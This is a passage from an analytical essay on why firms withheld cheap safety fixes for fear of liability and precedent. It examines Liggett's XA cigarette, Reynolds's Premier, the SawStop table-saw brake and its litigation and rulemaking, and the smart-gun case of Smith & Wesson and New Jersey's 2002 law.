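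Liggett had sold far more cigarettes in the past than it could expect to sell in the future. Its share of the American market had fallen from over 20% to less than 3%, and the XA was expected to win only a tenth of the share Liggett once held. Several decades of smokers might sue, so the added liability for past sales could easily outweigh the savings on future claims. But Liggett's business was failing, and some of its managers saw the XA as the way to save it. The extra sales could have been worth nearly as much as everything the company had left.

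Greer died of lung cancer in 1985, and Liggett says his files on the project are missing. Greer had arranged for a lawyer to attend every XA meeting and for the legal department to collect the notes, so that Liggett could refuse to produce them in court. Little is known about the decision, and even less would be known if Ross had not kept copies.

### Pressure from competitors

If the XA succeeded, plaintiffs could cite it against every cigarette maker in the country, while the sales would go to Liggett. Liggett had no reason to consider the legal risk to its rivals unless they found a way to penalize it.

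Lawrence Meyer, an outside lawyer for Liggett from 1974 to 1986, is the main witness who says they did. In 1998 he agreed to testify for the state of Washington, after Liggett settled with several states and waived its right to keep his advice secret. His lawyer filed a proffer, a summary of his expected testimony. It describes Greer as under pressure from Liggett's defence lawyers and from other companies, which feared "infinite liability" because a safe cigarette would be a "direct or implied admission that all other cigarettes were unsafe".

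Meyer's later testimony, as the U.S. Department of Justice describes it, was more specific. He said that Brown & Williamson, another manufacturer, had threatened Liggett's "very existence". It might exclude Liggett from the companies' agreements to share the work and expense of defending lawsuits, and perhaps expel it from the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association. Liggett was the smallest and weakest of the companies, and paying for its own defence could have ruined it. Meyer also said that Greer had him write a memo warning Liggett's managers that giving in to this pressure might break antitrust law, so they should never mention the threats outside the company.

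The evidence for a threat from Philip Morris is weaker. Mold said Dey told him in 1981 that a Philip Morris executive had threatened trouble if Liggett launched the XA. The Justice Department attributes the story to Dey himself, but he denied that anyone had made such threats.

Meyer was describing events from two decades before, and Greer, his close friend, could no longer confirm or dispute them. The proffer is also a lawyer's summary. Ross's notes, which date from the time, offer some support. They record Meyer telling a meeting that other tobacco companies would see the XA as "a catastrophic event". The remark shows that Liggett's lawyers expected hostility from competitors, but it doesn't prove that anyone made a threat. In his 1977 memo, Greer argued from Liggett's own risks in court. Most likely, Liggett's lawyers already wanted to stop the XA, and pressure from rivals gave them a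 second reason or helped them to win the argument. There isn't enough evidence to say whether the project would have survived if it had faced only the lawyers' opposition or only the pressure from rivals.

An older understanding among the companies also gave them less reason to develop a safer cigarette. In 1983 two Reynolds scientists, Alan Rodgman and Frank Colby, described what the industry called the gentlemen's agreement. Any company that discovered how to make an essentially safe cigarette would share the discovery with the others, and no company would do medical research on live animals in its own laboratories. In 1981, when Temple University proposed a study of how to remove certain chemicals from smoke, Colby wrote that Reynolds had no incentive to pay for it because the company would have to give away any useful results. Under the agreement, a company that invented a safer cigarette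 would take the legal risk first and couldn't keep the extra sales for long.

The companies didn't keep the agreement strictly. Liggett patented the XA and paid an outside firm to run its mouse tests. Reynolds ran its own animal laboratory, which staff called the mouse house, from 1965 to 1970. One of its scientists later said that Reynolds closed the laboratory to avoid collecting information that might harm the company. Officials said that an industry research council could do the work more efficiently, and a toxicologist hired by Reynolds's lawyers in 1985 attributed the closure to poor management and overspending. The motive could therefore have been fear of making an admission or ordinary cost-cutting.

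The Justice Department won its racketeering case in 2006. Judge Gladys Kessler held the industry liable on both racketeering counts but exempted Liggett from the remedies, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order*. She found, among other things, that the companies had concealed evidence, destroyed documents and abused lawyers' confidentiality to protect themselves in lawsuits. An appeals court unanimously upheld the finding of liability in May 2009, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. The finding on confidentiality fits Greer's handling of the XA notes. But a judgment that the industry deceived the public for decades doesn't by itself establish that Brown & Williamson threatened Liggett, or that a threat stopped the XA. The department's proposed findings on those points are still accusations backed by testimony.

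### Reynolds's Premier

Fear of admission was not always enough to stop a safer cigarette, since Reynolds sold one called Premier. In 1981 its chief executive, Gerald Long, proposed a product that would taste like a cigarette and that government bodies might declare safe. Premier reached test markets in 1988. It heated tobacco instead of burning it, so the smoker inhaled mostly water and glycerol, with nicotine, and avoided many of the carcinogens that burning produces.

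The legal worry was the same. In 1987 a lawyer at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, the industry's leading defence firm, warned that Premier "seriously undercuts" the argument that nobody could design a cigarette differently. Reynolds's own lawyers expected plaintiffs to ask why the company hadn't made Premier years earlier, and prepared answers. They didn't stop the product, but they decided what the company could say about it. Just before the launch, a member of its legal department told sales staff that customers would push them to call Premier safe and that they must refuse. The approved word was "cleaner". According to SourceWatch's *Project XA*, Reynolds told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that promoting one cigarette as safer would be "an indictment of the tobacco industry".

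One employee asked why they were killing themselves to make the product safe if they weren't going to sell it as safe. A firm that makes a safety fix may still lose much of the gain if fear of admission keeps it from telling buyers why they should want it.

Premier failed quickly. Smokers disliked its taste and had trouble drawing on it. Three months after the launch, shipments were 95% below Reynolds's first projections, and the company withdrew it at the end of February 1989. Franker advertising wouldn't have improved the taste, though it might have persuaded some smokers to put up with it.

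The American Medical Association, the American Public Health Association and state health departments all opposed Reynolds's Premier, and the medical association led an effort to have the FDA regulate it as a device for delivering a drug. They rejected the idea that selling a "safer cigarette" could improve public health. They had some grounds for this, because a cigarette with a reputation for safety may keep people smoking who would otherwise quit, or bring back those who already have. But their response was discouraging for a manufacturer, because Reynolds had made a product with fewer carcinogens and attracted a demand for regulation that its ordinary cigarettes had so far escaped. Its lawyers had already warned its marketing staff that the FDA had classed cigarettes as drugs at least three times because of claims in their advertising. The Justice Department reports that public health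 experts, by contrast, encouraged Liggett to publish its work on the XA.

Three differences may explain why Reynolds went ahead when Liggett didn't, though these are inferences from the two records, and no document compares the decisions directly. Long wanted the product and told his staff that it might be among the most important projects of their careers, whereas Liggett's executives let Greer overrule them. Reynolds was also much larger, so a threat to exclude it from the joint defence would have carried less weight. Finally, Premier was a new kind of device, which made it easier to argue that nobody could have built it earlier, while the XA was an ordinary cigarette with two additives, and a jury might well wonder why Liggett hadn't put them in sooner.

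### Whether legal protection would have changed the outcome

Givelber used the industry's files to test the assumption behind Rule 407, and found that cigarette makers considered how a fix would look in court. They knew that work on a safer product might help smokers who were already ill sue them, and their lawyers planned extensively for this. Reynolds's lawyers concluded that the rule would give the company almost no protection, because its defence was that cigarettes couldn't be made safer, so the feasibility of a safer one would come up in any lawsuit over their design.

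He then argues that the companies would probably have behaved the same way even if no plaintiff could ever have used a safer cigarette as evidence. Since 1954 they had told the public that their products did no harm, which meant there was nothing to fix. Outside the courtroom, that denial reassured smokers, who might otherwise have quit, and helped the companies avoid regulation by the FDA and the FTC. Executives who had to answer questions from Congress also had reason to avoid knowing too much, since lying under oath is a crime. Once federal law required a warning on every pack, the companies could tell juries that smokers had known the risks.

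Britain offers only a partial check on the liability explanation, because American liability may have shaped what companies said there too. British smokers seldom sued, in part because the loser of a lawsuit pays the winner's costs, yet British American Tobacco also denied that smoking had been proved to cause disease. But in May 1980 an internal paper at the company proposed admitting that smoking probably harmed a small share of heavy smokers, and blamed "the severe constraint of the American legal position" for the policy of denial. Within a year Colby, of Reynolds, met the British company's research director to argue against the proposal. The company continued its policy of denial.

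Givelber's answer also treats the denial as fixed, though it was partly a legal strategy. In 1966 a lawyer for American Tobacco advised its scientists that painting tar on mice would look to a jury like an "admission" that such experiments meant something. In 1980 a Reynolds lawyer told marketing staff that they couldn't reassure worried smokers because of "product liability". A rule that kept only the safer cigarette out of court would have left this reason for denial in place. Complete immunity from lawsuits might have changed more. Givelber's conclusion is therefore convincing about rules of evidence but less so about liability in general.

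It also fits the rest of the industry better than it fits Liggett. Most of the companies had no safer cigarette that smokers would buy, so they gave up little by denying that they needed one. Liggett, by contrast, had a product, a patent, a sales target and a basement full of palladium. Greer's written objections were mainly about lawsuits. If evidence about the XA had been inadmissible in court, he would have lost his strongest argument, and Liggett's rivals would have had much less reason to threaten the company.

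Liggett's later conduct gives this some support. In the mid-1990s Bennett LeBow, who controlled the company, acknowledged that smoking causes lung cancer. Within a few years its scientists had resumed work on the XA process, and an affiliate, Vector Tobacco, used it in a cigarette called Omni, which it advertised as having reduced carcinogens. One would expect this order of events if the denial had been the obstacle. But by then Liggett also had new owners and had settled with the states, so its change of position wasn't the only difference. The fear of lawsuits also remained, since LeBow testified in 2002 that concerns about litigation were part of the reason for moving the safer-cigarette work out of Liggett and into a separate company.

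## Table saws that stop on contact with skin

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. In 1999 Stephen Gass, an Oregon patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, worked out how to stop the blade before it cut off a finger. From 2000 he tried to license the device, SawStop, to the big tool makers, but every negotiation failed. Company papers and testimony show that the makers worried about lawsuits over their ordinary saws, much as Liggett's lawyers had worried about its older cigarettes. But cost is a more serious rival explanation here, because most table saws are cheap. Gass's patents also gave the makers a strong reason to object when he asked the government to require such technology.

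### How the device works

A SawStop saw sends a weak electrical signal through the blade. Wood hardly affects the signal, but a human body absorbs part of it, so the signal drops when someone touches the blade. A sensor detects the drop and releases a spring, which drives a block of aluminium into the teeth. The blade stops and falls below the table. It stops in less than five milliseconds, according to *Revised Final Table Saws Market Research Report* (Israel, Baumann and Baxter, 2016), a study for the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator of household products.

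Gass based the design on calculations he described to a newspaper, in an article that the Power Tool Institute (2006), the toolmakers' trade association, later sent to the CPSC. Woodworkers feed wood at about a foot a second, so the blade has to stop within about a hundredth of a second to keep a cut shallower than an eighth of an inch. He calculated that this would take around 1,000 pounds of force.

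The depth of the cut is roughly the speed of the hand multiplied by the time the blade takes to stop. If the blade stops in five milliseconds, a hand moving at a foot a second gets a cut about a sixteenth of an inch deep. Kickback, in which the blade catches the wood and throws it at the user, is more dangerous because it can pull a hand into the blade at up to 200 inches a second, according to the institute. At that speed the cut would be about an inch deep. Gass accepted that SawStop would not prevent every amputation.

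The brake can also fire when no finger is near, usually because the wood is very wet or the blade has touched metal. Each firing ruins the blade and the brake cartridge, which together cost the owner about $100 to $160 in 2015. Users can switch the system off before cutting wet wood, but then they lose its protection.

### The saws for which the fix was cheap

Emergency rooms treated about 28,300 people who had touched a table saw blade in 2001, according to CPSC's *Petition for Performance Standards for Table Saws* (2006), a staff briefing. About 15% of these injuries were amputations. The staff estimated 55,300 injuries in total, including those treated elsewhere, at a cost to society of $2.13 billion. The industry counted about 8 million table saws in use in the United States, so the average saw caused about $266 of harm a year.

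The staff thought the device would add about $100 to the price of a saw, while the institute said it could add more than $150. Either amount is small compared with several years of harm at $266 a year, even if the device prevents only half of that harm. Whether it is small compared with the price of the saw depends on the type of saw.

| Type of saw | Price in 2006 | $100 as a share of the price |
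|---|---|---|
| Bench (light and portable) | $100–$500 | 20–100% |
| Contractor (on legs, with a bigger motor) | $150–$1,000 | 10–67% |
| Cabinet (heavy, for workshops) | $1,200–$3,000 | 3–8% |

Bench saws make up about three-quarters of sales. At a meeting in March 2011, the makers' representatives said that the median consumer saw cost $160 and that the device would add about $150 to the price, according to CPSC's *Log of Meeting* (2011). On those figures, the device would nearly double the price.

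Cost and harm are harder to compare for bench saws, because nobody knows how many of the injuries they cause. The Commission's estimates of their share have ranged from 10.5% to 60.9%, according to the Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule*. Salon's *Power tool industry too powerful to regulate?*, a 2013 investigation, gives the Commission's average cost per injury as $35,000. At that cost, with 49,176 blade injuries a year (the Commission's later estimate) and 5.35 million bench saws that last seven and a half years each, a bench saw would cause about $1,470 of harm over its life at the higher share and about $250 at the lower. These rough figures combine estimates from different years. They suggest that a $150 device that prevented most blade injuries would be worth roughly its price or much more, but that a $500 device might not be.

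Estimates of how much the device adds to the price of a saw have risen. SawStop put the extra parts at $58 a saw and Black & Decker put them at $74, but a maker also has to redesign the saw to hold the brake and withstand the jolt. SawStop spent about $700,000 on tooling for its first bench saw, and the institute expected redesign to cost each company $2 million to $10 million. In 2023 the Commission estimated that bench saw prices could rise by as much as $285 to $700. SawStop's own bench saw cost at least $1,299 when it came out in 2015, but SawStop builds premium saws in small numbers, so its price is a poor guide to what a mass producer would charge. Gass thought the cheapest saws with the device could sell for $299.

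The device was therefore a cheap safety fix for cabinet saws, compared with either the saw's price or the harm. For the cheapest bench saws, it was expensive compared with the price and possibly compared with the harm. The institute's members mostly sell bench saws, so the companies that refused SawStop were often those whose products it would have made most expensive relative to their original price.

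### The licensing talks

Delta, the first company Gass approached, fits that explanation less well. Its Unisaw, a cabinet saw, sold for roughly half the $2,900 that SawStop later charged for its own, so a $150 device would have added about 10% to the price. Gass said Delta took four months to turn him down, on the advice of its marketing staff, and that the message was "Safety doesn't sell."

In August 2000 he and his partners, also patent lawyers, took a prototype to a woodworking fair in Atlanta and pushed hot dogs into the moving blade. They received invitations to visit several companies, and in November they briefed the institute. CPSC engineers examined the prototype and in July 2001 declared the concept valid.

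Ryobi came closest to a deal. In January 2002 it signed a licence agreeing to pay SawStop 3% of each saw's wholesale price, rising to as much as 8% if the technology spread widely. If the device proved feasible, Ryobi would have 18 months to put it on its saws. Gass sent the contract back to have a small mistake corrected, but Ryobi never returned it. A Ryobi lawyer later told a jury that the company had been busy with an acquisition and lost interest. Its former general counsel testified that SawStop had always asked for too much, which is hard to reconcile with Ryobi having signed the contract.

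The royalty alone also only weakly explains why firms resisted the fix on cheap saws. On a bench saw with a wholesale price of $150, a 3% royalty is $4.50 and an 8% royalty is $12, both far less than the cost of the parts. On a $1,500 cabinet saw, an 8% royalty is $120, which is more than the parts cost.

### Fear of lawsuits over ordinary saws

For decades, saw makers argued in court that everyone knows a saw is dangerous, so a user who got hurt must have been careless. SawStop weakened this defence by showing that a maker could protect careless users too.

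Salon quotes industry testimony and documents that show concern about liability. David Peot, Ryobi's former director of advanced technologies, testified that people in the industry worried that if one company made an improvement relevant to injury lawsuits, "other manufacturers could be at a disadvantage". In April 2002 a Bosch memo predicted that a competitor's technology would nearly eliminate amputations and create "a new and significant liability concern for our corporation". The institute's product liability committee recorded in its minutes that "liability exposure has increased" because the device had appeared at the Atlanta fair. Peter Domeny, who chaired the committee and ran product safety at Bosch, confirmed in a 2008 deposition that members had discussed the liability implications, but he disputed Gass's story that he had lost sleep over them.

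The Bosch memo dates from the months when companies were still deciding about SawStop, so it is good evidence that the fear was real, but it doesn't record a decision to refuse the device. The fear also differed from Liggett's. Liggett expected its own new cigarette to discredit its older brands, whereas Bosch expected a competitor's device to discredit Bosch's saws whether or not Bosch used it, so Bosch had little to gain by refusing alone.

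Suppose there are two makers, and each will owe an extra $50 million for past injuries once either sells the device. A maker that adopts it saves $20 million in future claims, after paying for the device. The table shows the first maker's result in millions of dollars.

| | Second maker refuses | Second maker adopts |
|---|---|---|
| First maker refuses | 0 | −50 |
| First maker adopts | −30 | −30 |

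If the second maker refuses the device, the first does better to refuse too. If the second adopts it, the first does better to adopt it too, because plaintiffs can already cite the device and refusing only adds new injuries. Each maker therefore wants to do what it expects the other to do. They could all refuse without any agreement, although an agreement would make them more certain of each other.

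A newcomer with no old saws can disrupt this arrangement. SawStop did so in December 2004, when it began selling cabinet saws after raising about $3 million from investors. If liability for past saws had been the other makers' only objection, they should then have adopted the device, at least on cabinet saws. They didn't, which suggests that cost or the patents also mattered. The fear of liability may have lasted longer for bench saws, because until 2015 a maker could argue that nobody had fitted the device to a small saw.

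### The makers' own reasons

In April 2003 Gass and his partners petitioned the CPSC to require all table saws to have a safety system that would limit a cut to an eighth of an inch when a hand approached the blade at a foot a second. The institute's lawyer replied in a letter of June 2006 that each company had independently decided not to take a licence.

In a letter, the Power Tool Institute said that Gass demanded an "exorbitantly high" royalty of 8%, refused to compensate makers if the device failed, and insisted on owning any improvements they made. It also said he had offered only an untested prototype that fired by mistake in wet wood. The institute left out the liability concerns its committee had discussed.

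Some of these objections were reasonable in 2001. A brake that works on a demonstration saw may fail after five years on building sites, and the saw's manufacturer would then face the lawsuit. The objections were weaker by 2006, when SawStop had sold about 2,000 saws, though none were portable.

The institute's representatives also told the CPSC at the 2011 meeting that they weren't sure they would use SawStop even without a licence fee. They thought that people used to SawStop might behave unsafely on ordinary saws, and that their own products were reasonably safe in careful hands. This shows that the royalty wasn't the only obstacle, though cost may still have been a motive, since a free licence would have left them to pay for parts and retooling.

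### Whether the device makes people careless

The institute also argued that SawStop owners would stop using the blade guard, which protects them from kickback as well as cuts. In the 2006 letter, it supported this by citing 50 occasions known to Gass on which someone had touched the blade of a SawStop, or one for every 40 sold. For ordinary saws, it estimated one blade injury a year for every 333 in use. It now says people are nearly five times as likely to touch the blade of a SawStop as that of an ordinary saw.

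The 2006 figures are not directly comparable. The SawStop count included every contact the company knew of, even nicks, while the count for ordinary saws was based on emergency room visits. SawStop also sold only cabinet saws at the time. These are built for heavy use, and the institute itself argues that they cause most table saw injuries, so they would probably have more contacts per saw with or without the brake.

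Even if the fivefold figure is right, the device prevents most amputations. By 2013 SawStop had counted about 2,000 accidents in which it believed the brake had prevented a serious injury, and two amputations, which is an amputation rate of about 0.1%. On ordinary saws, about 15 of every 100 emergency-room injuries are amputations. Five times as many contacts, or 500, would produce about 0.5 amputations at SawStop's rate, one-thirtieth as many. SawStop relied on customers' reports and probably missed some cases, but the result would reverse only if it had missed a great many.

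The argument is stronger for injuries the brake can't prevent, such as an eye hit by a flying splinter, because a user who leaves off the guard has less protection from them. But the institute admitted in 2006 that it had no statistics on whether SawStop owners used their guards less, and many owners of ordinary saws had already removed their guards because they got in the way.

### How refusing SawStop led to lawsuits

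In April 2005 Carlos Osorio was cutting flooring near Boston on a Ryobi bench saw that his employer had bought for $179. His left hand slid into the blade. He needed five operations, and his medical bills passed $384,000. He hadn't been using the guard, which would once have made a lawsuit over the injury almost hopeless.

Gass testified for Osorio that he had shown SawStop to Ryobi in 2000 and that it would add less than $150 to the price of a saw. Rule 407 didn't bar this evidence, because the rule covers only measures taken after an injury and SawStop saws had gone on sale the year before Osorio was hurt. In 2010 the jury awarded him $1.5 million. The jurors found him 35% at fault, but this didn't reduce the award because they held Ryobi liable for breach of warranty as well as negligence.

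Ryobi appealed, arguing that the device would make a light, cheap saw heavy and expensive, and that the verdict in effect condemned every cheap bench saw. The federal appeals court for the First Circuit disagreed in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc.* (2011). Under Massachusetts law, a jury weighs the cost of a safer design along with its feasibility, its drawbacks, and the gravity and likelihood of the danger. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the safer design is worth its cost. The jury had also heard that Ryobi was developing its own skin-detecting system with competitors, so the company's safety research had become evidence for the plaintiff.

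By May 2013 injured users had filed about 150 lawsuits over the makers' failure to use such technology, and the makers had settled about 70. Only three had gone to trial: Osorio's, one in Los Angeles that ended with a hung jury and then a settlement, and one in Chicago in which the jury found for Ryobi. The makers had feared that SawStop would cause lawsuits over ordinary saws, and it did even though they hadn't adopted it. Turning it down also let plaintiffs argue that the company had seen a working solution and declined it.

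Even so, the lawsuits may have cost the makers less than the device would have. The institute's members sold about 425,000 saws a year. Fitting SawStop to all of them at $150 each would have cost $64 million a year, before the makers passed any of it on to buyers. If all 150 plaintiffs had won as much as Osorio, the makers would have owed $225 million, or about three and a half years of fitting the device. The Commission estimated that table saws were injuring about 67,000 people a year, most of whom never sued. Because the makers paid for only a small part of the harm, they could have refused on cost alone. Gass similarly said that they would have adopted the technology "within months" if they had had to pay for the injuries.

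### The antitrust suit

In 2014 SawStop sued the makers for conspiring to keep its device off the market. It alleged that they met in October 2001, during the institute's annual meeting, and agreed that either all of them would adopt the technology or none would. They then allegedly chose not to adopt it, so that they could keep telling juries that the device wasn't viable. SawStop also alleged that a lawyer for one of the companies had said a court might regard the device as infeasible if it stayed off the market for a time.

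A trial judge dismissed the case. In *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker Inc* (2015), the Fourth Circuit appeals court revived the boycott claim but rejected SawStop's claims that the makers had manipulated voluntary safety standards. At that stage the judges had to assume that the facts in the complaint were true, so they did not decide whether the meeting went as SawStop described.

The boycott claim never went to trial. In *SD3 II, LLC v. Black & Decker* (2018), the Fourth Circuit held that SawStop had sued too late, because it had known of its claim by 2003 and its time to sue had run out by 2007. Companies in the position of the two makers in the example would have reason to make an "all or nothing" agreement, but they would also have reason to refuse separately if each expected the others to refuse. The makers' refusals alone therefore can't prove that they had an agreement.

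In 2003 five saw makers, including Ryobi, Bosch and Black & Decker, formed a joint venture to develop their own system for preventing blade injuries. Peot testified that in more than 30 years of working with the institute he had never seen its members, normally fierce competitors, develop something together. SawStop called the venture a smokescreen. The institute says that the venture produced a faster system than SawStop's, but that the threat of a patent suit kept it off the market.

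### Depending on one patent holder

A maker that designs a saw around another company's patented brake also needs that company's cooperation for later models. Gass's terms would have given him the rights to any improvements. Grizzly, which makes contractor and cabinet saws, tried to get a licence in 2000 and 2007. According to Israel and colleagues, Grizzly told the CPSC that SawStop had insisted on the device in every Grizzly model. Grizzly would then have lost control of decisions about its whole range, whatever the royalty.

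A government rule could make this dependence compulsory. Regulators usually prefer a performance standard, which states the result a product must achieve, to a design mandate, which prescribes the method. The 2003 petition asked for a performance standard, and Gass told the Commission that SawStop was only one way to meet it. But in 2004 he had told a newspaper that it would be "difficult to come up with anything" outside the scope of his patents. If one company's patents cover every practical way of achieving the required result, its competitors must license the patented design or leave the market, as they would under a design mandate.

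Some patents make this especially likely because they cover a result more than a way of achieving it. According to the Power Tool Institute, several of SawStop's appear to cover any system that reacts to contact quickly enough, however it works. A strict standard also leaves fewer alternatives, because fewer designs can react in time. The petition would have allowed about ten milliseconds to stop or withdraw the blade. In 2017 the Commission proposed limiting the cut to 3.5 millimetres in a test probe approaching at one metre a second, which allows about 3.5 milliseconds. The Commission later pointed to two European systems that detect a hand before it touches the blade, but one reportedly adds more than $15,000 to the cost of a saw, and the other came on a machine costing over €44,000.

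Bosch's experience shows that the patents were a real barrier. In 2015 it announced the Reaxx, a bench saw that detected skin and pushed the blade below the table without damaging it. At SawStop's request, the International Trade Commission, a federal agency that can block imports, barred the saw from the United States for infringing SawStop's patents. Bosch's 2002 memo had warned of a "significant liability concern", but 13 years later, after SawStop had shown juries that a safer saw was possible, the company was willing to sell one.

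SawStop had also become less willing to share. Gass told Israel and colleagues that he would license the patents for 8% of the wholesale price, but only if the government required the technology, because otherwise cheaper competitors would put him out of business. In 2014 SawStop declined to tell UL, a private body that writes safety standards, which SawStop patents a proposed standard would require. A German firm, TTS Tooltechnic Systems, bought SawStop in 2017. Two years later its chief executive told the CPSC that it was no longer simple to say what a licence should include. SawStop then pledged to open one patent, number 9,724,840, to everyone if the Commission's rule took effect. But it kept many others, and in May 2024 it sued Felder, which made one of the European systems the Commission had cited. Most of this account comes from the institute, an opponent of the rule, but the lawsuits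 and the limits of the pledge support its main point.

SawStop's later refusals to license its technology can't explain why the makers turned it down in 2001 and 2002, when Gass was offering it to all of them. By turning it down, the makers also helped to bring about those refusals, since SawStop had less reason to withhold licences before it had its own saws to protect. Loss of design control explains the makers' opposition to a federal rule better than it explains the failure of the first talks.

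The makers did accept a redesign that they controlled. In 1999 they had told the CPSC that the blade guard was fine and that users needed education. In 2007 they introduced a new modular guard that they had developed together, even though it could have suggested to a jury that the old one was inadequate. By 2021 they had sold more than 7 million saws with the new guard. The guard helped them resist regulation, because the CPSC must by law rely on a voluntary standard that adequately addresses a hazard and that most makers follow.

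### The withdrawn rule

In July 2006, the CPSC's commissioners voted 2–1 to start work on a rule, but the chairman resigned within days and the remaining two couldn't agree. The Commission began work in 2011, proposed the 3.5-millimetre standard in 2017 and issued a revised proposal in November 2023. By then it put the cost of table saw injuries at $3.91 billion a year. A reviewer cited by the institute put it at less than half that and concluded that the rule would leave society $388 million a year worse off. The SBA Office of Advocacy, a federal office that represents small businesses, called the Commission's analysis of the effects on them deficient (*Advocacy Comments on CPSC’s Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws*, 2024).

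In August 2025, under new leadership, the Commission dropped the proposal. In its *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025), CPSC objected to rules that impose unnecessary costs, restrict choice or reduce competition, much as the institute had. Consumer advocates called the decision "politics and cruelty", according to ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws*. The formal notice in the Federal Register (2025) took effect on 29 September 2025, and any future rule would need a new proposal. There is little sign of one, and in September 2026 CPSC (2026) announced that it was removing more old regulations.

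So no federal rule requires skin detection on table saws, and buyers who want it have to pay for it. A patent on using the blade's momentum to pull it below the table expires in 2026, though others last into the 2030s. Once all the patents have expired, the cost of parts could still explain why a $200 bench saw lacks the device, but neither that cost nor the patents would be a good explanation for a $2,000 cabinet saw without it.

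## Handguns that only their owner can fire

A few years after inventing SawStop, Gass asked regulators to require such technology on every table saw. Many American gun owners similarly expected that once shops sold a "smart" or personalised handgun, which only an authorised user can fire, lawmakers would make the technology compulsory. A New Jersey law already provided for that. Smart guns are therefore a good test of fear of precedent, though most of those who acted on the fear were customers and gun-rights groups, not manufacturers.

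### Smart guns and simple locks

The best-known smart gun, the iP1 from the German company Armatix, is a small-calibre pistol that fires only when it is close to a special watch. A thief or a child without the watch can't fire it, but the UNC School of Government's *Smart Guns* points out that the owner can't either if the watch battery is dead.

In 2014 the Armatix iP1 pistol and watch together cost about $1,800. Smith & Wesson's *Form 10-KSB* (2002), the annual report of a leading American gunmaker, gives suggested prices of $250 to $1,000 for its ordinary pistols, so the iP1 was not a cheap safety fix compared with the price of a handgun. Testers from the National Rifle Association (NRA), the largest gun-rights group, found its performance "disappointing at best, and alarming at worst", according to America's 1st Freedom's *We Test The Armatix iP1, The Not-So-Smart Gun* (2015). The NRA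 publishes that magazine and opposes smart-gun mandates, so its test wasn't independent, but a hacker also reportedly defeated the lock with $15 worth of magnets. Too few people owned an iP1 to show how much harm it would prevent.

A mechanical lock is far simpler than a handgun that only its owner can fire. Smith & Wesson was supplying trigger locks with all its handguns by October 1997, when the Clinton administration praised it for doing so at a White House ceremony, according to the Violence Policy Center's *Smith & Wesson “Clarification” of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker*.

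### What Smith & Wesson agreed to

In March 2000 Smith & Wesson, then the country's largest handgun maker, signed an agreement with the federal government, two state attorneys general and a group of cities and counties. The local governments promised to drop their lawsuits over gun violence. In return the company accepted a series of design changes, which the U.S. Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) listed in HUD's *Agreement Between Smith & Wesson and the Departments of the Treasury*:

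| Change | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A separate lock supplied with every gun | 60 days |
| Handguns that a child under six can't readily operate | 12 months |
| A built-in lock on every gun | 24 months |
| Smart-gun technology in all new models | 36 months |

The company also promised to spend 2% of its firearms revenue on developing smart guns, which would have come to about $2 million a year.

The agreement covered much more than design. Smith & Wesson could sell only through dealers who followed a code of conduct, which required them, for example, to stop selling semiautomatic assault weapons and to make every buyer pass a safety course or exam. A five-member commission would oversee the agreement, including its design rules, and manufacturers would choose only one member. Smith & Wesson therefore gave up some control over its designs, but according to Hausman, a trade journalist, it said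 it could either let others determine its fate or take part and "exercise some control".

Two clauses gave competitors a reason to worry about precedent. If the eight largest manufacturers signed up, smart-gun technology would have to go into all new firearms, not just new models. If other companies accepted stricter terms, Smith & Wesson would have to adopt them too once the signatories together made half of the handguns sold in the country. HUD (2000) also put pressure on other companies the next day by announcing that it would tell 3,200 public housing authorities to prefer guns from makers that adopted the code.

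### The boycott

The NRA's chief lobbyist called Smith & Wesson's agreement "a futile act of craven self-interest" in *NRA Condemns Smith & Wesson Sell-Out* (2000), a statement from the group's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA. The NRA called for a boycott, and by December other gunmakers were shunning the company, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Gunmakers not about to run up white flag*.

Smith & Wesson's sales fell by roughly half, a company spokesman told the Associated Press in *Smith & Wesson bites the bullet*, and in October 2000 the company laid off about 125 workers. It made an operating profit of $13 million in the year to April 2000, then lost $4 million in the next six months. Its British owner, Tomkins, had bought it for $112.5 million in 1987 and sold it for $15 million in May 2001.

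The sale price exaggerates the damage from the boycott. Tomkins was also to recover $50 million it had lent the company, according to The Auto Channel's *Tomkins Disposes of Smith & Wesson* (2001). The buyer took on the lawsuits, which lowered the price, and Tomkins was already selling its other leisure businesses to concentrate on engineering. Handgun sales were also falling nationwide, partly because buyers no longer feared new restrictions under a Republican president, according to ABC News' *Falling Sales Concern Gun Industry*. But a general slump doesn't explain why Sturm, Ruger overtook Smith & Wesson in handgun sales in the summer of 2000, a few months after the agreement.

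The locks probably didn't cause the boycott, since customers had been getting them for more than two years. The new owner, Saf-T-Hammer, was a five-person company that made trigger locks and planned to add them to Smith & Wesson's products. It also continued work on a smart gun, mostly with federal grants. The Bush administration didn't enforce the 2000 agreement, and customers came back. Smith & Wesson (2003) reported sales of $69.0 million in the nine months to January 2003, up from $52.8 million a year earlier. The company had also returned to American ownership and begun importing popular Walther pistols, so the end of the agreement wasn't the only reason for the recovery. Still, gun buyers seem to have objected much more to the deal with the government than to the devices.

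### New Jersey's 2002 law

New Jersey turned the feared precedent into a legal procedure. Under the New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 130*, it worked as follows:

1. Every six months, the state's attorney general reported on whether personalised handguns were available. They counted as available once a manufacturer had delivered one production model to a licensed dealer in any state. The gun also had to be as reliable as ordinary handguns.
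2. In the 24th month after the attorney general reported that they were available, the state police had to start preparing a list of approved models, which could take six months.
3. From the sixth month after the list came out, New Jersey dealers could sell only personalised handguns and antiques. Police, soldiers and competitive shooters were exempt.

Delivering a smart gun to a shop in California could therefore end the sale of ordinary handguns in New Jersey about three years later, even if nobody bought it. The law's sponsor, state senator Loretta Weinberg, wanted it to encourage manufacturers to develop smart guns, but by 2014 both supporters and critics agreed that it had not, according to WGBH's *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide* (2014).

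Suppose a large gunmaker could earn $300,000 a year from a smart gun and already earns $2 million a year from ordinary handguns in New Jersey. If launching the smart gun creates a 25% chance of losing the New Jersey business, the expected loss is $500,000 a year. The company would refuse to launch it even if the technology were free. The reliability test adds to the problem, because a better smart gun is more likely to pass and put the New Jersey business at risk.

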